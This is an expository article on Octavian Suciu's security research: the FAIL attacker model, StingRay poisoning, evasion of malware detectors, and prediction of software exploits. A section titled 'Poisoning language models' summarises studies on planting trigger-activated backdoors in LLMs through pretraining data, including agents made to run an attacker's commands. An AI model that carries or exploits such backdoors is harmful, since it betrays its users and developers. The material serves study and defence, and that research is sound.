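# Octavian Suciu: research on attacks against machine learning, exploit prediction and the privacy of AI agents

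## Career, collaborators and the basic ideas of the field

Octavian Suciu is a computer security researcher at Google Research. He studies how attackers can manipulate programs that learn from data, and how such programs can help defenders decide which software flaws to fix first. He received his doctorate from the University of Maryland, College Park, in 2021. His best-known work is the FAIL model, a way of describing what an attacker on a machine learning system knows and can change. He also led the work on Expected Exploitability, a score for how likely someone is to develop a working attack on a software flaw. Since 2025 he has published on privacy, including when an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a person's behalf) should share that person's data.

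### Career

Suciu began doing research as an undergraduate at the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca in Romania. In the acknowledgments of his dissertation, *Data-Driven Techniques for Vulnerability Assessments* (2021), he credits Rodica Potolea and Mihaela Dînșoreanu there with showing him how to define a research question and answer it rigorously. By August 2015 he was a graduate student in Maryland, according to the University of Maryland's *Research Paper by Dumitras on Twitter Behavior to be Presented at USENIX* (2015), a news item about his first listed paper. That October, CPS-VO's project page *Empirical Models for Vulnerability Exploits* (2015) listed him among the researchers working under Tudor Dumitraș, who became his doctoral adviser. The project's premise was that counting the flaws in a program's source code is a poor way to measure its security, because attackers never exploit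 some of them. In much of his later work, Suciu tries to determine which flaws attackers will exploit.

He also did internships during his doctorate. He credits Scott Coull and Jeffrey Johns with getting him to scale academic ideas up to real security datasets, and William Hewlett with showing him how applied research can meet business needs. His funding came from the Maryland Procurement Office, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and its research agency DARPA.

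The university scheduled his defence for 25 October 2021 (*PhD Defense*, 2021). The dissertation joins three largely separate projects. The first mines Twitter for early signs that attackers are already using a software flaw. The second predicts whether anyone will develop a working attack on a flaw. The third examines attacks on the prediction systems themselves, which learn from tweets, write-ups and code that anyone, including an attacker, can post. This concern links his work on software flaws to his work on attacks against machine learning.

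Less is documented about Suciu's career after 2021. He probably held a postdoctoral post at the Maryland Cybersecurity Center. A website that compiles researchers' profiles lists the post, and he still gave Maryland as his affiliation on Suciu, Nelson and colleagues' *Expected Exploitability* in August 2022 and on Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues' *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* in 2023, though the affiliation does not show what job he held. He moved to Google between the 2023 paper and June 2025, when he gave Google as his affiliation on two preprints listed under that month on the bibliography page *Octavian Suciu*.

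### Papers and collaborators

Suciu did nearly all of this work with co-authors. The table gives his position in the author list for the papers up to 2023. The details come from the BibTeX records of DBLP, a computer science bibliography, except in the last row, where the venue comes from the research page of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). EPSS is a public daily score for the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days.

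| Paper | Year | Venue | Suciu's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media* | 2015 | USENIX Security Symposium | 2nd of 3 |
| *Summoning Demons* | 2017 | Preprint | 2nd of 6 |
| *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* | 2018 | USENIX Security Symposium | 1st of 5 |
| *Too Big to FAIL* | 2018 | Security Protocols workshop | 4th of 4 |
| *Poison Frogs!* | 2018 | NeurIPS | 4th of 7 |
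| *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* | 2018, 2019 | AAAI symposium, then IEEE Security and Privacy Workshops | 1st of 3 |
| *Expected Exploitability* | 2022 | USENIX Security Symposium | 1st of 5 |
| *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* | 2023 | IEEE European Security and Privacy Workshops | 3rd of 5 |

USENIX Security is one of the main academic conferences on computer security, and NeurIPS is one of the largest on machine learning. In both fields the first author has usually done most of the work, but *Too Big to FAIL* lists its four authors alphabetically, so Suciu's last place doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

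Suciu describes who did what on the three papers behind the dissertation, which is better evidence than author order. On the 2015 Twitter paper, he collected and analysed the data and chose the measurements, while Carl Sabottke built and evaluated the classifier and designed the attacks on it. On *Expected Exploitability*, Suciu did most of the building himself. Connor Nelson wrote the part that analyses code in Perl, Ruby and Python, Tiffany Bao helped choose the measurements, and Zhuoer Lyu examined individual flaws for the case studies. Suciu and Dumitraș designed the FAIL model together.

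Dumitraș is the only person who co-wrote all of Suciu's papers up to 2022, apart from the malware paper with Coull and Johns. He is an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering, according to the University of Maryland's *Tudor Dumitraș* page, and he calls his field data-driven security. He writes on his own University of Maryland page that the aim is to give security an evidence-based foundation, with defences that rest on a close understanding of what real attackers do. Before Maryland he spent two and a half years at Symantec Research Labs, where he built WINE, one of the first platforms through which the security industry shared field data with academics. It let him measure how long attacks on previously unknown flaws go unnoticed. Suciu also used WINE to find out when the flaws in his own dataset were first attacked in the real world.

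Four other collaborators were important to Suciu's work on attacking machine learning. Radu Mărginean, a co-author on both FAIL papers, implemented the attack on an image classifier. Yiğitcan Kaya and Suciu sorted earlier attacks and defences into the FAIL scheme, and Kaya built a defence that looks for the training examples behind a particular mistake. Hal Daumé III, Suciu and Dumitraș designed StingRay, the poisoning attack in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*. Tom Goldstein is the last-named author of *Poison Frogs!*, a paper on poisoning neural networks, and later sat on Suciu's dissertation committee.

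### Public statements on AI

There is no known interview, talk or post in which Suciu discusses AI risk in his own name. Reporters who covered his papers quoted other people. Dark Reading's *Which Security Bugs Will Be Exploited?* (2022) quoted Dumitraș and an outside data scientist, Jay Jacobs, on *Expected Exploitability*. Its article on EPSS, *Machine Learning Improves Prediction of Exploited Vulnerabilities*, quoted Jacobs and Sasha Romanosky, two of Suciu's co-authors on that project. USENIX offers a video of the 2022 conference presentation, which is about exploit prediction.

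Suciu comes closest to a general judgement in his dissertation, where he writes that defences against attacks on machine learning are usually short-lived, because later work breaks them, and that researchers often misjudge what a real attacker can do. These opinions are about the security of classifiers and don't commit him to a view on whether, for example, advanced AI is dangerous.

Suciu is also a co-author of a 2026 paper, *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, which is listed on Peter Kairouz's Google Research page. The paper argues that AI agents should follow society's norms and expectations, and that engineers should design them to do so. As a co-author, Suciu presumably agrees, but the paper has about fifty authors and there is no way to tell which parts are his.

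### A malware detector and how to attack it

A small invented example introduces most of the field's vocabulary. Suppose a company wants to catch ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. The company records how many files each program rewrites per minute and how many unfamiliar servers it contacts. Such measurements are called features. The company gathers a few thousand programs that an antivirus service has already labelled "malicious" or "benign", and a learning algorithm searches them for a rule that separates the two groups. The rule might be to add the number of files to twice the number of servers and flag the program if the total is above 10.

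That rule is a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to assign labels to new ones. The labelled programs are its training data. The company checks how well it works on test data, programs whose labels the algorithm did not have during training. In the notation Suciu uses, a classifier is a function *h* : *X* → *Y*. It takes an instance *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), a list of feature values, and returns a label *y*. Here *n* is 2, and the decision boundary between the two labels is the straight line *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ = 10.

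A piece of ransomware that rewrites 9 files a minute and contacts 2 servers scores 13, so the detector flags it. If its author slows it down to 5 files a minute, the score drops to 9 and the detector no longer flags it, though it still encrypts everything. This is an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes an input at test time so that a trained classifier mislabels it, without changing the classifier itself.

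Evasion only works if the attacker controls the thing to be misclassified. Suciu gives the example of an attacker who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. The attacker cannot edit the app, but may be able to influence what the detector learns. Suppose the app scores 8, safely below the threshold. The attacker writes real malware that behaves much like the app, with scores of 8 and 9, and releases it where the company collects its samples. The antivirus service correctly labels these programs malicious. In the next round of training, the algorithm lowers the threshold to perhaps 7.5 to fit the new samples, so the detector now classifies the competitor's app as malicious too.

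This is a poisoning attack, in which someone inserts or alters training examples so that the resulting classifier makes the errors they want. More specifically, it is clean-label poisoning, because the attacker did not change the labels and a person checking the training data by hand would find nothing wrong.

In the toy example, lowering the threshold to 7.5 also flags every other harmless program that scores between 7.5 and 10, and the company would probably notice the complaints. A targeted attacker therefore wants to limit these extra errors, which is easier against more flexible classifiers because their boundary can shift around a single point without moving elsewhere. Other attackers want to cause as many errors as possible. Suciu cites earlier work on spammers who fill their messages with ordinary dictionary words, so that a spam filter comes to treat all words as signs of spam and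 blocks legitimate mail. The filter becomes useless, and its owner may switch it off.

So far the attacker has known the detector's rule, which is a strong assumption in practice. An attacker without access to the company's detector can collect some programs, train a substitute detector on them, called a surrogate model, and prepare the attack on that. The attack is transferable if it also works on the real detector. If the surrogate's threshold is 10 and the company's is 8.5, the slowed-down ransomware, with its score of 9, gets past the surrogate but not the company's detector. The attack can also fail if the company uses a third feature that the attacker doesn't know about, such as the reputation of the program's publisher.

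Researchers often test transferability by giving the attacker's model and the victim's model different learning algorithms and checking whether the attack still works. Suciu argues that varying only the algorithm can miss the obstacle a real attacker would face, because companies that sell security products tend to rely on keeping their features secret, while the algorithm may be well known.

Many studies of evasion assume a white-box attacker, one who knows everything about the victim's model and training data. This is sensible for testing a defence, since a defence that holds against such an attacker should hold against weaker ones. But most security-critical systems are proprietary, so the assumption is a bad one for estimating danger, and a successful white-box attack is only weak evidence that an outsider could do the same. Suciu and Dumitraș designed the FAIL model to make such assumptions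 explicit.

### Vulnerabilities and exploits

The other half of Suciu's work concerns ordinary software. A bug is any way a program departs from what its designers intended. A vulnerability is a bug that can compromise security, and an exploit is an input that triggers it. The Heartbleed vulnerability of 2014 let outsiders read data that the OpenSSL library was supposed to protect, and a flaw in Microsoft's file-sharing software let the WannaCry ransomware spread in 2017. Other vulnerabilities only let an attacker crash a program.

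Exploits differ in what they can do. A proof of concept is code that triggers a vulnerability, often only by crashing the program. People usually write one when they report a flaw, so that the vendor can reproduce it. Such code is often fragile, and the accompanying reports can be incomplete or wrong. Suciu cites a study in which researchers spent 3,600 hours trying to reproduce memory corruption flaws in Linux from public information and succeeded for only 55% of them. A functional exploit achieves the full security impact the vulnerability allows, for example by taking control of which instructions the program runs next. An attacker can adapt it to real targets by changing the payload, the part that does the damage.

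Dumitraș told Dark Reading that if attackers are exploiting a flaw in the wild, a functional exploit must exist, but that some functional exploits have no known attack behind them. Predicting functional exploits depends mostly on the software and the skill needed to break it, while predicting actual attacks would also require a model of what attackers want.

The distinction matters because defenders can't fix every vulnerability at once. The US government's National Vulnerability Database recorded about 4,600 vulnerabilities in 2010 and 18,300 in 2020. Suciu cites an estimate that attackers use only around 5% of vulnerabilities in real attacks. A good prediction of which ones deserve attention would save defenders a lot of work. A classifier is a natural tool for this, since it can label vulnerabilities as "exploited" or "not exploited" in the same way that it labels programs as "malicious"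 or "benign".

However, the labels are less reliable than in the malware example. A working exploit proves that a flaw is exploitable, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it isn't, because a skilled attacker may write one later or may already have one and keep it secret. Some of the training data also come from strangers on the internet. In their Twitter project, Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitraș found that an attacker could degrade the predictor by posting fraudulent tweets that imitate most features of the informative ones. The damage depends on what the attacker knows about the predictor and which of its features they can imitate.

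## How the FAIL model describes an attacker, and what its tests found

How much damage an attacker can do depends on what they know and what they can change. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) complained that many studies of attacks on machine learning leave one or both unstated. Studies also used the term "black-box" to mean different things. In one, the black-box attacker knew every feature the victim's classifier used, and in another they had only the raw data behind the features.

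Suciu and colleagues checked whether a set of earlier attack studies had stated and tested the attacker's limits. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who developed a well-known evasion attack, state that the attacker knows the model, and they test what happens when the attacker doesn't. But they don't state that the attacker must also know and be able to alter every pixel of the image. This requirement hardly matters for a photograph, but it matters a lot for a malware detector whose maker keeps some features secret.

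### Four dimensions

The FAIL model splits an attacker's strength into four parts. Each one puts questions to whoever designs or tests a system.

| Dimension | What it describes | Questions for the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Feature knowledge | The features the attacker knows | Which features could stay secret? Could the attacker get their exact values? |
| Algorithm knowledge | The learning algorithm the attacker uses in place of the victim's | Does the attacker know the type of algorithm, the training procedure or the learned parameters? |
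| Instance knowledge | The labelled examples the attacker has | How much of the training set do they have? Is it enough to train a good surrogate? |
| Leverage | The features the attacker can change | Which features can they alter, and with what side effects? |

In the ransomware detector example from the previous section, the ransomware's author may know that the detector counts files and servers, but not that it also checks the publisher's reputation (feature knowledge). They may guess that the rule is a weighted sum (algorithm knowledge) and may have a few hundred samples of their own (instance knowledge). They can slow the program down but can't improve its publisher's reputation (leverage). An attacker can know a feature without being able to change it, such as a flaw's severity score in a public database.

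The first three dimensions determine how closely the attacker's surrogate matches the real classifier, and leverage limits the examples the attacker can build. Researchers can start from a white-box attacker, weaken one dimension at a time and see how this affects the attack. Suciu, Dumitraș and two of their co-authors also described the model in the workshop paper *Too Big to FAIL*.

### StingRay

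Suciu and colleagues designed a clean-label attack called StingRay to test the FAIL model on poisoning as well as evasion. The attack makes the classifier mislabel one particular target.

The attacker starts with examples that resemble the target and already carry the label they want it to receive. They copy a few of the target's features into each one. A single example has little effect, but different examples receive different features, and together they lead the classifier to associate the target's features with the wrong label. The attacker discards any example that does visible damage by itself and tries the rest on a surrogate classifier. If the surrogate still classifies the target correctly, or its general performance falls too far, the attacker abandons the attack.

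A poisoning attack fails if the labeller recognises the poisoned samples. Suciu and colleagues tested this for Android malware by building altered apps and submitting them to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products. Of the 11,847 altered apps whose originals were still considered benign, 89% kept the benign label.

They measured side effects with the Performance Drop Ratio (PDR):

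PDR = performance of the poisoned classifier ÷ performance of the clean classifier

A PDR of 1 means no visible damage. For the malware detector, performance means the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags). The clean detector had an F1 score of 0.94. With a PDR of 0.99, the poisoned one scores 0.94 × 0.99, or about 0.93, a drop that an operator would be unlikely to notice.

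### Results with weaker attackers

Suciu and colleagues ran three series of tests. In the first, they used JSMA, an existing evasion attack, to try to make a neural network misread handwritten digits. In the second, they used StingRay against a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. In the third, they used it against their reconstruction of Drebin, an Android malware detector with a linear decision boundary and 545,333 features. To keep the comparison simple, they left out the step in which StingRay discards damaging examples.

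The perceived success rate is the share of attempts that work on the attacker's surrogate. For StingRay, the attacker launches only the attempts that worked on the surrogate, and the actual success rate is the share of all attempts that work on both the surrogate and the victim. The evasion figures for the victim count every attempt, including those that failed on the surrogate. The table gives success against the victim in percent. Where a cell has several numbers, each is for a different degree of the same limit.

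| What the attacker lacks | Evasion, digits | StingRay, photographs | StingRay, Android malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| Some features | 3, 7 | 63, 71 | 3, 12 |
| The exact algorithm or its settings | 10, 20 | 65, 67 | 33, 35 |
| Part of the training set | 18 | 68 | 27 |
| Power to change some features | 4, 34, 80 | 70, 71, 78 | 32 |

The evasion attack depended heavily on inside knowledge. The researchers hid features from the attacker by cropping the edges off the attacker's copies of the images, while the victim's model used the whole images. The attack's success rate fell from 80% to 3% in one test and 7% in another, but the attacker would have believed it was 67% and 86%, respectively.

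Changing the network's design also cut the attack's success rate to 10% and 20%. Earlier work on the same attack had found that success stayed above 80% after such changes, and concluded that the design hardly mattered. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the way the earlier attackers built their training data gave them an unusually close copy of the victim.

StingRay's actual success at poisoning the photograph classifier stayed between 62% and 78% across all eleven settings, so hiding things from the attacker achieved little. On Android malware, its actual success fell from 50% to 3% and 12% in two settings with hidden features, though the attacker perceived success rates of 79% and 77%. Actual success also fell to 27% when the attacker had only a tenth of the training data. StingRay's poison seems to need particular clean examples around it, and an attacker who can't see the training set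 may build on examples that aren't in it.

Suciu and colleagues also ran the white-box version on a predictor of software exploits that draws partly on Twitter, and on a predictor of which organisations will suffer a data breach. StingRay succeeded in 6% of attempts on the first and 34% on the second. The 34% is an average of two scenarios. Attackers who could alter only a few of the features succeeded 5% of the time, and those without that limit succeeded 63% of the time.

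### How the defences fared

They tried three defences, all of which clean the training data. Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) tests training examples one by one and throws out those that make the classifier noticeably worse. Target-aware RONI (tRONI), the team's own variant, measures only their effect on one known mistake, so it helps after someone has noticed the mistake. Micromodels trains small classifiers on successive periods of the data and uses their votes to identify suspicious examples. It assumes that an attack is short enough to spoil only a few periods.

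None of the three defences could run on photographs. RONI and tRONI would have required training over 50,000 neural networks for each threshold, and the images had no reliable dates for Micromodels to use. On malware, RONI often timed out, so the team compared the defences on 97 successful attacks for which it finished. RONI corrected none of them, tRONI corrected 15%, and Micromodels rejected the entire training set.

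On the exploit predictor, tRONI corrected 40% of the mistakes but lowered the PDR to 0.67. Micromodels found the poison but corrected none of the mistakes, and it flagged so many genuine examples of exploited flaws that the PDR fell to 0.33. Micromodels did best on data breaches, where it corrected 55% of the mistakes at a PDR of 0.91. tRONI corrected 20% there, and RONI timed out.

Suciu and colleagues conclude that existing defences, where they apply, are easy to bypass. That conclusion is fair for RONI on malware, since RONI looks for examples that do harm individually and StingRay's examples do harm only together. In the image tests, the defences failed because they required too much computation or lacked the data they needed, not because the attack bypassed them.

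### Secret features and limited leverage

The tests suggest that keeping some features secret and using features an attacker can't change can each help protect a classifier. For the linear malware detector, secrecy cut the attack's actual success rate to 12% or less, and letting the attacker change only about 40% of the features cut it from 50% to 32%.

Neither helped much with photographs. An attacker who could change three quarters of each image succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 70% for one who could change all of it. The paper's explanation is that discarding some of the changes leaves the poison looking more natural. But the test used only 100 targets, and the software introduced some randomness, so the eight-point gap could easily be chance. The safer reading is that limiting the attacker's leverage did not reduce the attack's success here.

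Another objection to relying on secrecy dates from the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies this principle to machine learning, advising designers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. It also advises anyone who relies on a secret to show that it can stay secret and that they can easily replace it after a leak. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) adds that secrecy can create a false sense of security and tends to make systems less robust over time.

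Secret features do poorly by this standard. A company can change a leaked password in seconds, but a leaked list of malware features may take months to replace. Suciu and colleagues also note that an attacker can sometimes change a secret feature indirectly or find a substitute for it. Their results therefore support using secrecy as an extra obstacle, but not as the foundation of a defence.

Limited leverage is a more reliable protection because it doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. The attack on the exploit predictor had a 6% success rate even when the attacker knew everything. The attacker couldn't edit the vulnerability databases that supplied many of the features, and often there weren't enough similar flaws to poison. A designer who draws features from several unrelated sources can disclose this without losing the protection.

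### Poison Frogs and malware evasion

Suciu also co-wrote *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), which studied poison images that look ordinary to a person but that the network represents internally much like the target. The attacker knows the network and its parameters but not the training data. In transfer learning, where a developer retrains only the last layer of an existing network, one poison image was enough for each of the 1,099 targets in a task of telling dogs from fish, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The task was unusually easy to attack, since the layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images and could memorise every one. When the developer retrained the whole network, a single image failed, and 50 images succeeded about 60% of the time on one pair of classes.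 Shafahi and colleagues criticised StingRay for needing poison images to make up at least 12.5% of every training batch, a share they thought unrealistic. Their attack used less than 0.1% of the data.

In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), Zhu studied attacks on networks the attacker doesn't know, and wrote that both 2018 attacks had worked only for white-box attackers. This is hard to reconcile with the FAIL tests, in which features, algorithms and training data were hidden from StingRay's attacker. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported clean-label poisoning of networks that the victim trains from scratch.

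Suciu also studied evasion with two researchers from the security company FireEye. In *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018) attacked MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. An attacker can't change those bytes freely without breaking the program, so they compared adding bytes at the end with altering unused gaps inside the file. They attacked a model they had trained on 12.5 million programs, a public one trained on 900,000, and a third they had trained on about 8,600, a dataset similar in size to those in earlier work. Adding 10,000 carefully chosen bytes at the end evaded the model with the most training data 71% of the time, the public one 33% and the one with the least training data 1%. An experiment using only the smallest dataset would have badly underestimated this attack. Random bytes never worked. Altering the gaps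 succeeded at most 28% of the time, but needed fewer bytes for the same effect. Appending works because MalConv ignores where in a file a pattern occurs, so enough added bytes can outweigh the suspicious parts. At most 2 of 400 altered programs that fooled one of the two models with more training data also fooled the other.

### Poisoning language models

These results are now dated because they concern classifiers from 2018, while much recent work on poisoning is about large language models. Those models learn from text that developers collect from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page has a little influence over the training data. Attackers usually aim to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

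In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and they did not test whether it survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

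A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a more dangerous behaviour, an agent that runs an attacker's command on the user's computer. In FAIL terms the attacker was weak. They knew nothing about the model or the rest of its data, and could only add text, up to 0.1% of the total. The backdoor survived later training on clean data. With the more effective type of trigger, it worked at least once in 32 tries for 13% of prompts in the smallest model and 93% in the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. With the other type, the largest model reached only about 10%. General benchmark scores stayed within a point of the clean models' scores, so a measure like PDR would not have detected the backdoor.

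In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much planted text would reach a training set by simulating an attacker who posts public comments. They found comment sections on 3.4% of web pages. About 72% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplied together, these rates give about 0.13% of documents, twice Wikipedia's share of one large training set. In their experiments, the poison tilted models towards one of two rival companies. Assistant training removed more of the effect in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues found the opposite. Perhaps ordinary training can overwrite a general preference but rarely changes a behaviour tied to a trigger that never appears in the training data.

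Poisoning that makes a model worse overall seems to follow a different rule from poisoning that plants a backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compared poisoned models with matched clean ones, much as PDR does, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to a power of the poisoned share of the data. So an attacker needs to poison a noticeable fraction of the data to make a model worse overall, but may need only a few hundred documents to plant a backdoor.

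*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows another problem with checking examples one at a time, as RONI does. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 5,000 number lists written by a model told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the new model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, the model answered in German in 72% of its responses to prompts containing a particular name, the trigger. It apparently learned from the clean data to link the behaviour to the name. The effect disappeared below a minimum number of poisoned examples, but above it a developer who tested the suspicious data separately could wrongly declare it safe.

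Some newer defences try to repair the model instead of cleaning its data. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) proposes a way to remove a backdoor from a model's weights, but someone has to identify the trigger first. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) doesn't require this. The defender plants another backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, hoping this also removes the unknown one. For this to work, backdoors for the same task must change the model in similar ways, so the defender still needs some idea of what the attacker wanted the model to do.

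## Predicting which software vulnerabilities will be exploited

The exploit predictor that StingRay attacked comes from Suciu's other line of work, aimed at helping companies decide which software flaws to fix first. Jacobs and colleagues count 25,068 new vulnerabilities in 2022, about a quarter more than the year before. They cite research showing that companies typically fix about 15.5% of their open vulnerabilities in a month.

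Many companies decide which flaws to patch first using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Its base score reflects factors such as whether an attacker needs a password and how much harm an attack would do. The score doesn't change when someone publishes attack code, and many flaws are rated as serious. A company that patched everything scored 7 or higher would have to patch 58% of all published vulnerabilities. According to Jacobs and colleagues, this would have covered 82% of those attacked in December 2022. But about 94% of the patches would have gone to flaws with no recorded attack that month, so the rule has high recall but very low precision.

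### The Twitter predictor

Victims of attacks, system administrators and security researchers often discuss new attacks online. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media* (2015), Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitraș used these discussions to detect vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting. They collected tweets from February 2014 to January 2015 that contained "CVE", the prefix of the standard vulnerability identifiers. After they removed older vulnerabilities, 5,865 remained. They labelled a vulnerability as exploited if it appeared in the antivirus company Symantec's descriptions of the attacks its products recognise. This applied to 77 of the vulnerabilities, or 1.3%.

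The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between two groups. It used 67 features: 31 words, 12 Twitter statistics such as the number of retweets and the average age of the accounts, and 24 facts from CVSS and vulnerability databases. "Patch" was informative about real attacks, since people often tweet about a patch to warn others once attacks have begun. "0day" was informative only about proofs of concept. Security specialists use it for a flaw that attackers exploit before its disclosure, but many Twitter users seem to apply it to any new flaw.

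No CVSS threshold gave a precision above 9%. When tuned to 45% precision, the Twitter predictor flagged exploited flaws a median of two days before Symantec's first signature or recorded detection. It flagged Heartbleed three hours after the first tweet about it, while the first known attack traffic came 21 hours after disclosure. The predictor could not give early warning for about a fifth of the exploited flaws, because the first tweet came after the signature.

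Seventy-seven examples is a small sample. In most tests, the training and test flaws came from the same months, so the classifier could learn from events that happened after those it had to predict. The labels were also incomplete. Symantec had no security product for Linux, so a Linux flaw that attackers used against Android phones was labeled unexploited, and a correct warning about it would have counted as an error. Precision and recall improved when the team kept only Microsoft and Adobe products, which Symantec covered well.

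Suciu repeated the work in his dissertation with 1.4 million tweets from about five years, and the median warning grew to five days. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect predictor, was 0.31, compared with 0.05 for the baselines. The predictions were still not accurate enough for a company to use as its patching list.

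Anyone can tweet, so Sabottke and colleagues also simulated attackers who post fraudulent messages. An attacker who tweeted random vulnerability numbers and security words could not push precision below 50%, even with a million tweets. An attacker who knew the features and made the wording of tweets about harmless flaws match that of tweets about exploited ones cut precision to 30%. One who also faked follower, friend and tweet counts cut it to about 20% with about 300,000 tweets. Fifteen thousand accounts cost less than $300, though making them look real would have cost more.

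The predictor outperformed CVSS even against the strongest attacker, because some features came from outside Twitter and the attacker couldn't delete other people's tweets. Using only tweets from the most informative 20% of users did not reduce precision and would exclude most fake accounts, but it would also give attackers a reason to hijack the trusted ones. These attackers tried to make the predictor useless overall, whereas the StingRay attack targeted individual vulnerabilities and rarely succeeded.

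### Expected Exploitability

Suciu's next system predicts whether anyone will develop a functional exploit, even one that attackers never use. It gives each vulnerability a score between 0 and 1, called Expected Exploitability (EE), which changes as people publish more about the vulnerability. For the paper *Expected Exploitability*, Suciu and colleagues gathered 103,137 vulnerabilities disclosed up to March 2020, with 278,297 technical write-ups and 48,709 proofs of concept. Twelve sources, including commercial attack tools and antivirus records, provided evidence of functional exploits for 32,093 of the vulnerabilities.

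The existence of a proof of concept, which some earlier predictors treated as a warning sign, is weak evidence that a vulnerability will be exploited, because many proofs of concept only crash the program. Their code is more informative. Every working exploit has to trigger the vulnerability, so if triggering it takes complicated code, a full exploit will probably be complicated too. But a complicated proof of concept may also contain parts of the finished exploit. A variable named "shellcode", for instance, suggests that the programmer has begun work on the code an attacker runs after breaking in. Complexity can therefore be a sign that an exploit is less likely or more likely, and the classifier, a neural network with two hidden layers, learns from past cases which patterns tend to precede an exploit.

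The team measured the complexity of code by converting it into syntax trees, which show how a program's parts fit together, and counting features such as branches, function calls and independent paths through the program. Many of the programs were malformed, so the team repaired them or used parsers that tolerate errors. About 58% of the proofs of concept were plain text, and the classifier used only the words from these.

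Using the code features alone, the model identified half of the exploited vulnerabilities that had such code with 93% precision. Precision dropped sharply beyond that point, partly because modern defences can stop even an advanced proof of concept from doing more than crashing its target. A set of 53 handpicked features, which included whether a proof of concept existed, performed worst of all the feature categories.

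Some of this success may come from recognising existing exploits, which is useful to defenders but easier than predicting new ones. Of the vulnerabilities with proofs of concept written in Ruby, 92% had functional exploits, because the collection included finished exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing defences.

Using all its chosen features 30 days after disclosure, EE reached 86% precision at 60% recall. The next best system, a version of the Twitter predictor retrained for the new task, reached 49% precision at the same recall. If 1,000 vulnerabilities had functional exploits, each system would find 600 of them, but EE would raise about 100 false alarms and the Twitter predictor over 600.

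Press coverage has called the 86% "accuracy", which is a different measure, the share of all labels that are correct. In this dataset, a program that labeled every flaw unexploited would be 69% accurate without finding any exploits.

Adding tweets did not improve EE. They mostly repeat the write-ups and rarely have room for the technical detail that shows how hard an exploit would be. Tweets are more useful for detecting attacks, because a victim can report an attack in one sentence.

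### Correcting unreliable labels

A "not exploited" label can be wrong because an exploit appears late or stays secret, or because the sources of evidence cover some products poorly, as Symantec does with Linux. Errors from poor coverage depend on the vulnerability's features, so a classifier may learn that Linux flaws are safe when they are only poorly observed.

Suciu and colleagues tested whether the evidence in each source was independent of eight common features, such as the type of flaw or the operating system. In every source, it depended on at least four of them. The known gaps in coverage make it likely that the labels are biased, but this dependence doesn't prove it, since attackers may really prefer certain products.

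Their remedy changes the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Let *p* be the classifier's estimate that a vulnerability is exploitable, and *y* its recorded label, with 1 for "exploited" and 0 for "not exploited". The usual loss for one example is

L = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

A confident prediction of an exploit therefore incurs a heavy penalty if the label is 0. Now let *q* be the chance that the data wrongly label an exploited vulnerability with some suspect feature as "not exploited". There are two ways for such a vulnerability to have the label 0. Either it isn't exploitable, with probability 1 − *p*, or it is and the evidence is missing, with probability *qp*. Together these make 1 − (1 − *q*)*p*, so the corrected loss for a suspect 0 label is

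L = −log(1 − (1 − *q*)*p*)

All other examples keep the usual loss.

In a hypothetical example, the classifier gives *p* = 0.9 to a Linux flaw labelled "not exploited". The usual loss, with natural logarithms, is −log(0.1), or 2.30. If half of all exploited Linux flaws lack evidence, *q* is 0.5 and the loss falls to −log(0.55), or 0.60. Training still pushes the score down, but much less strongly.

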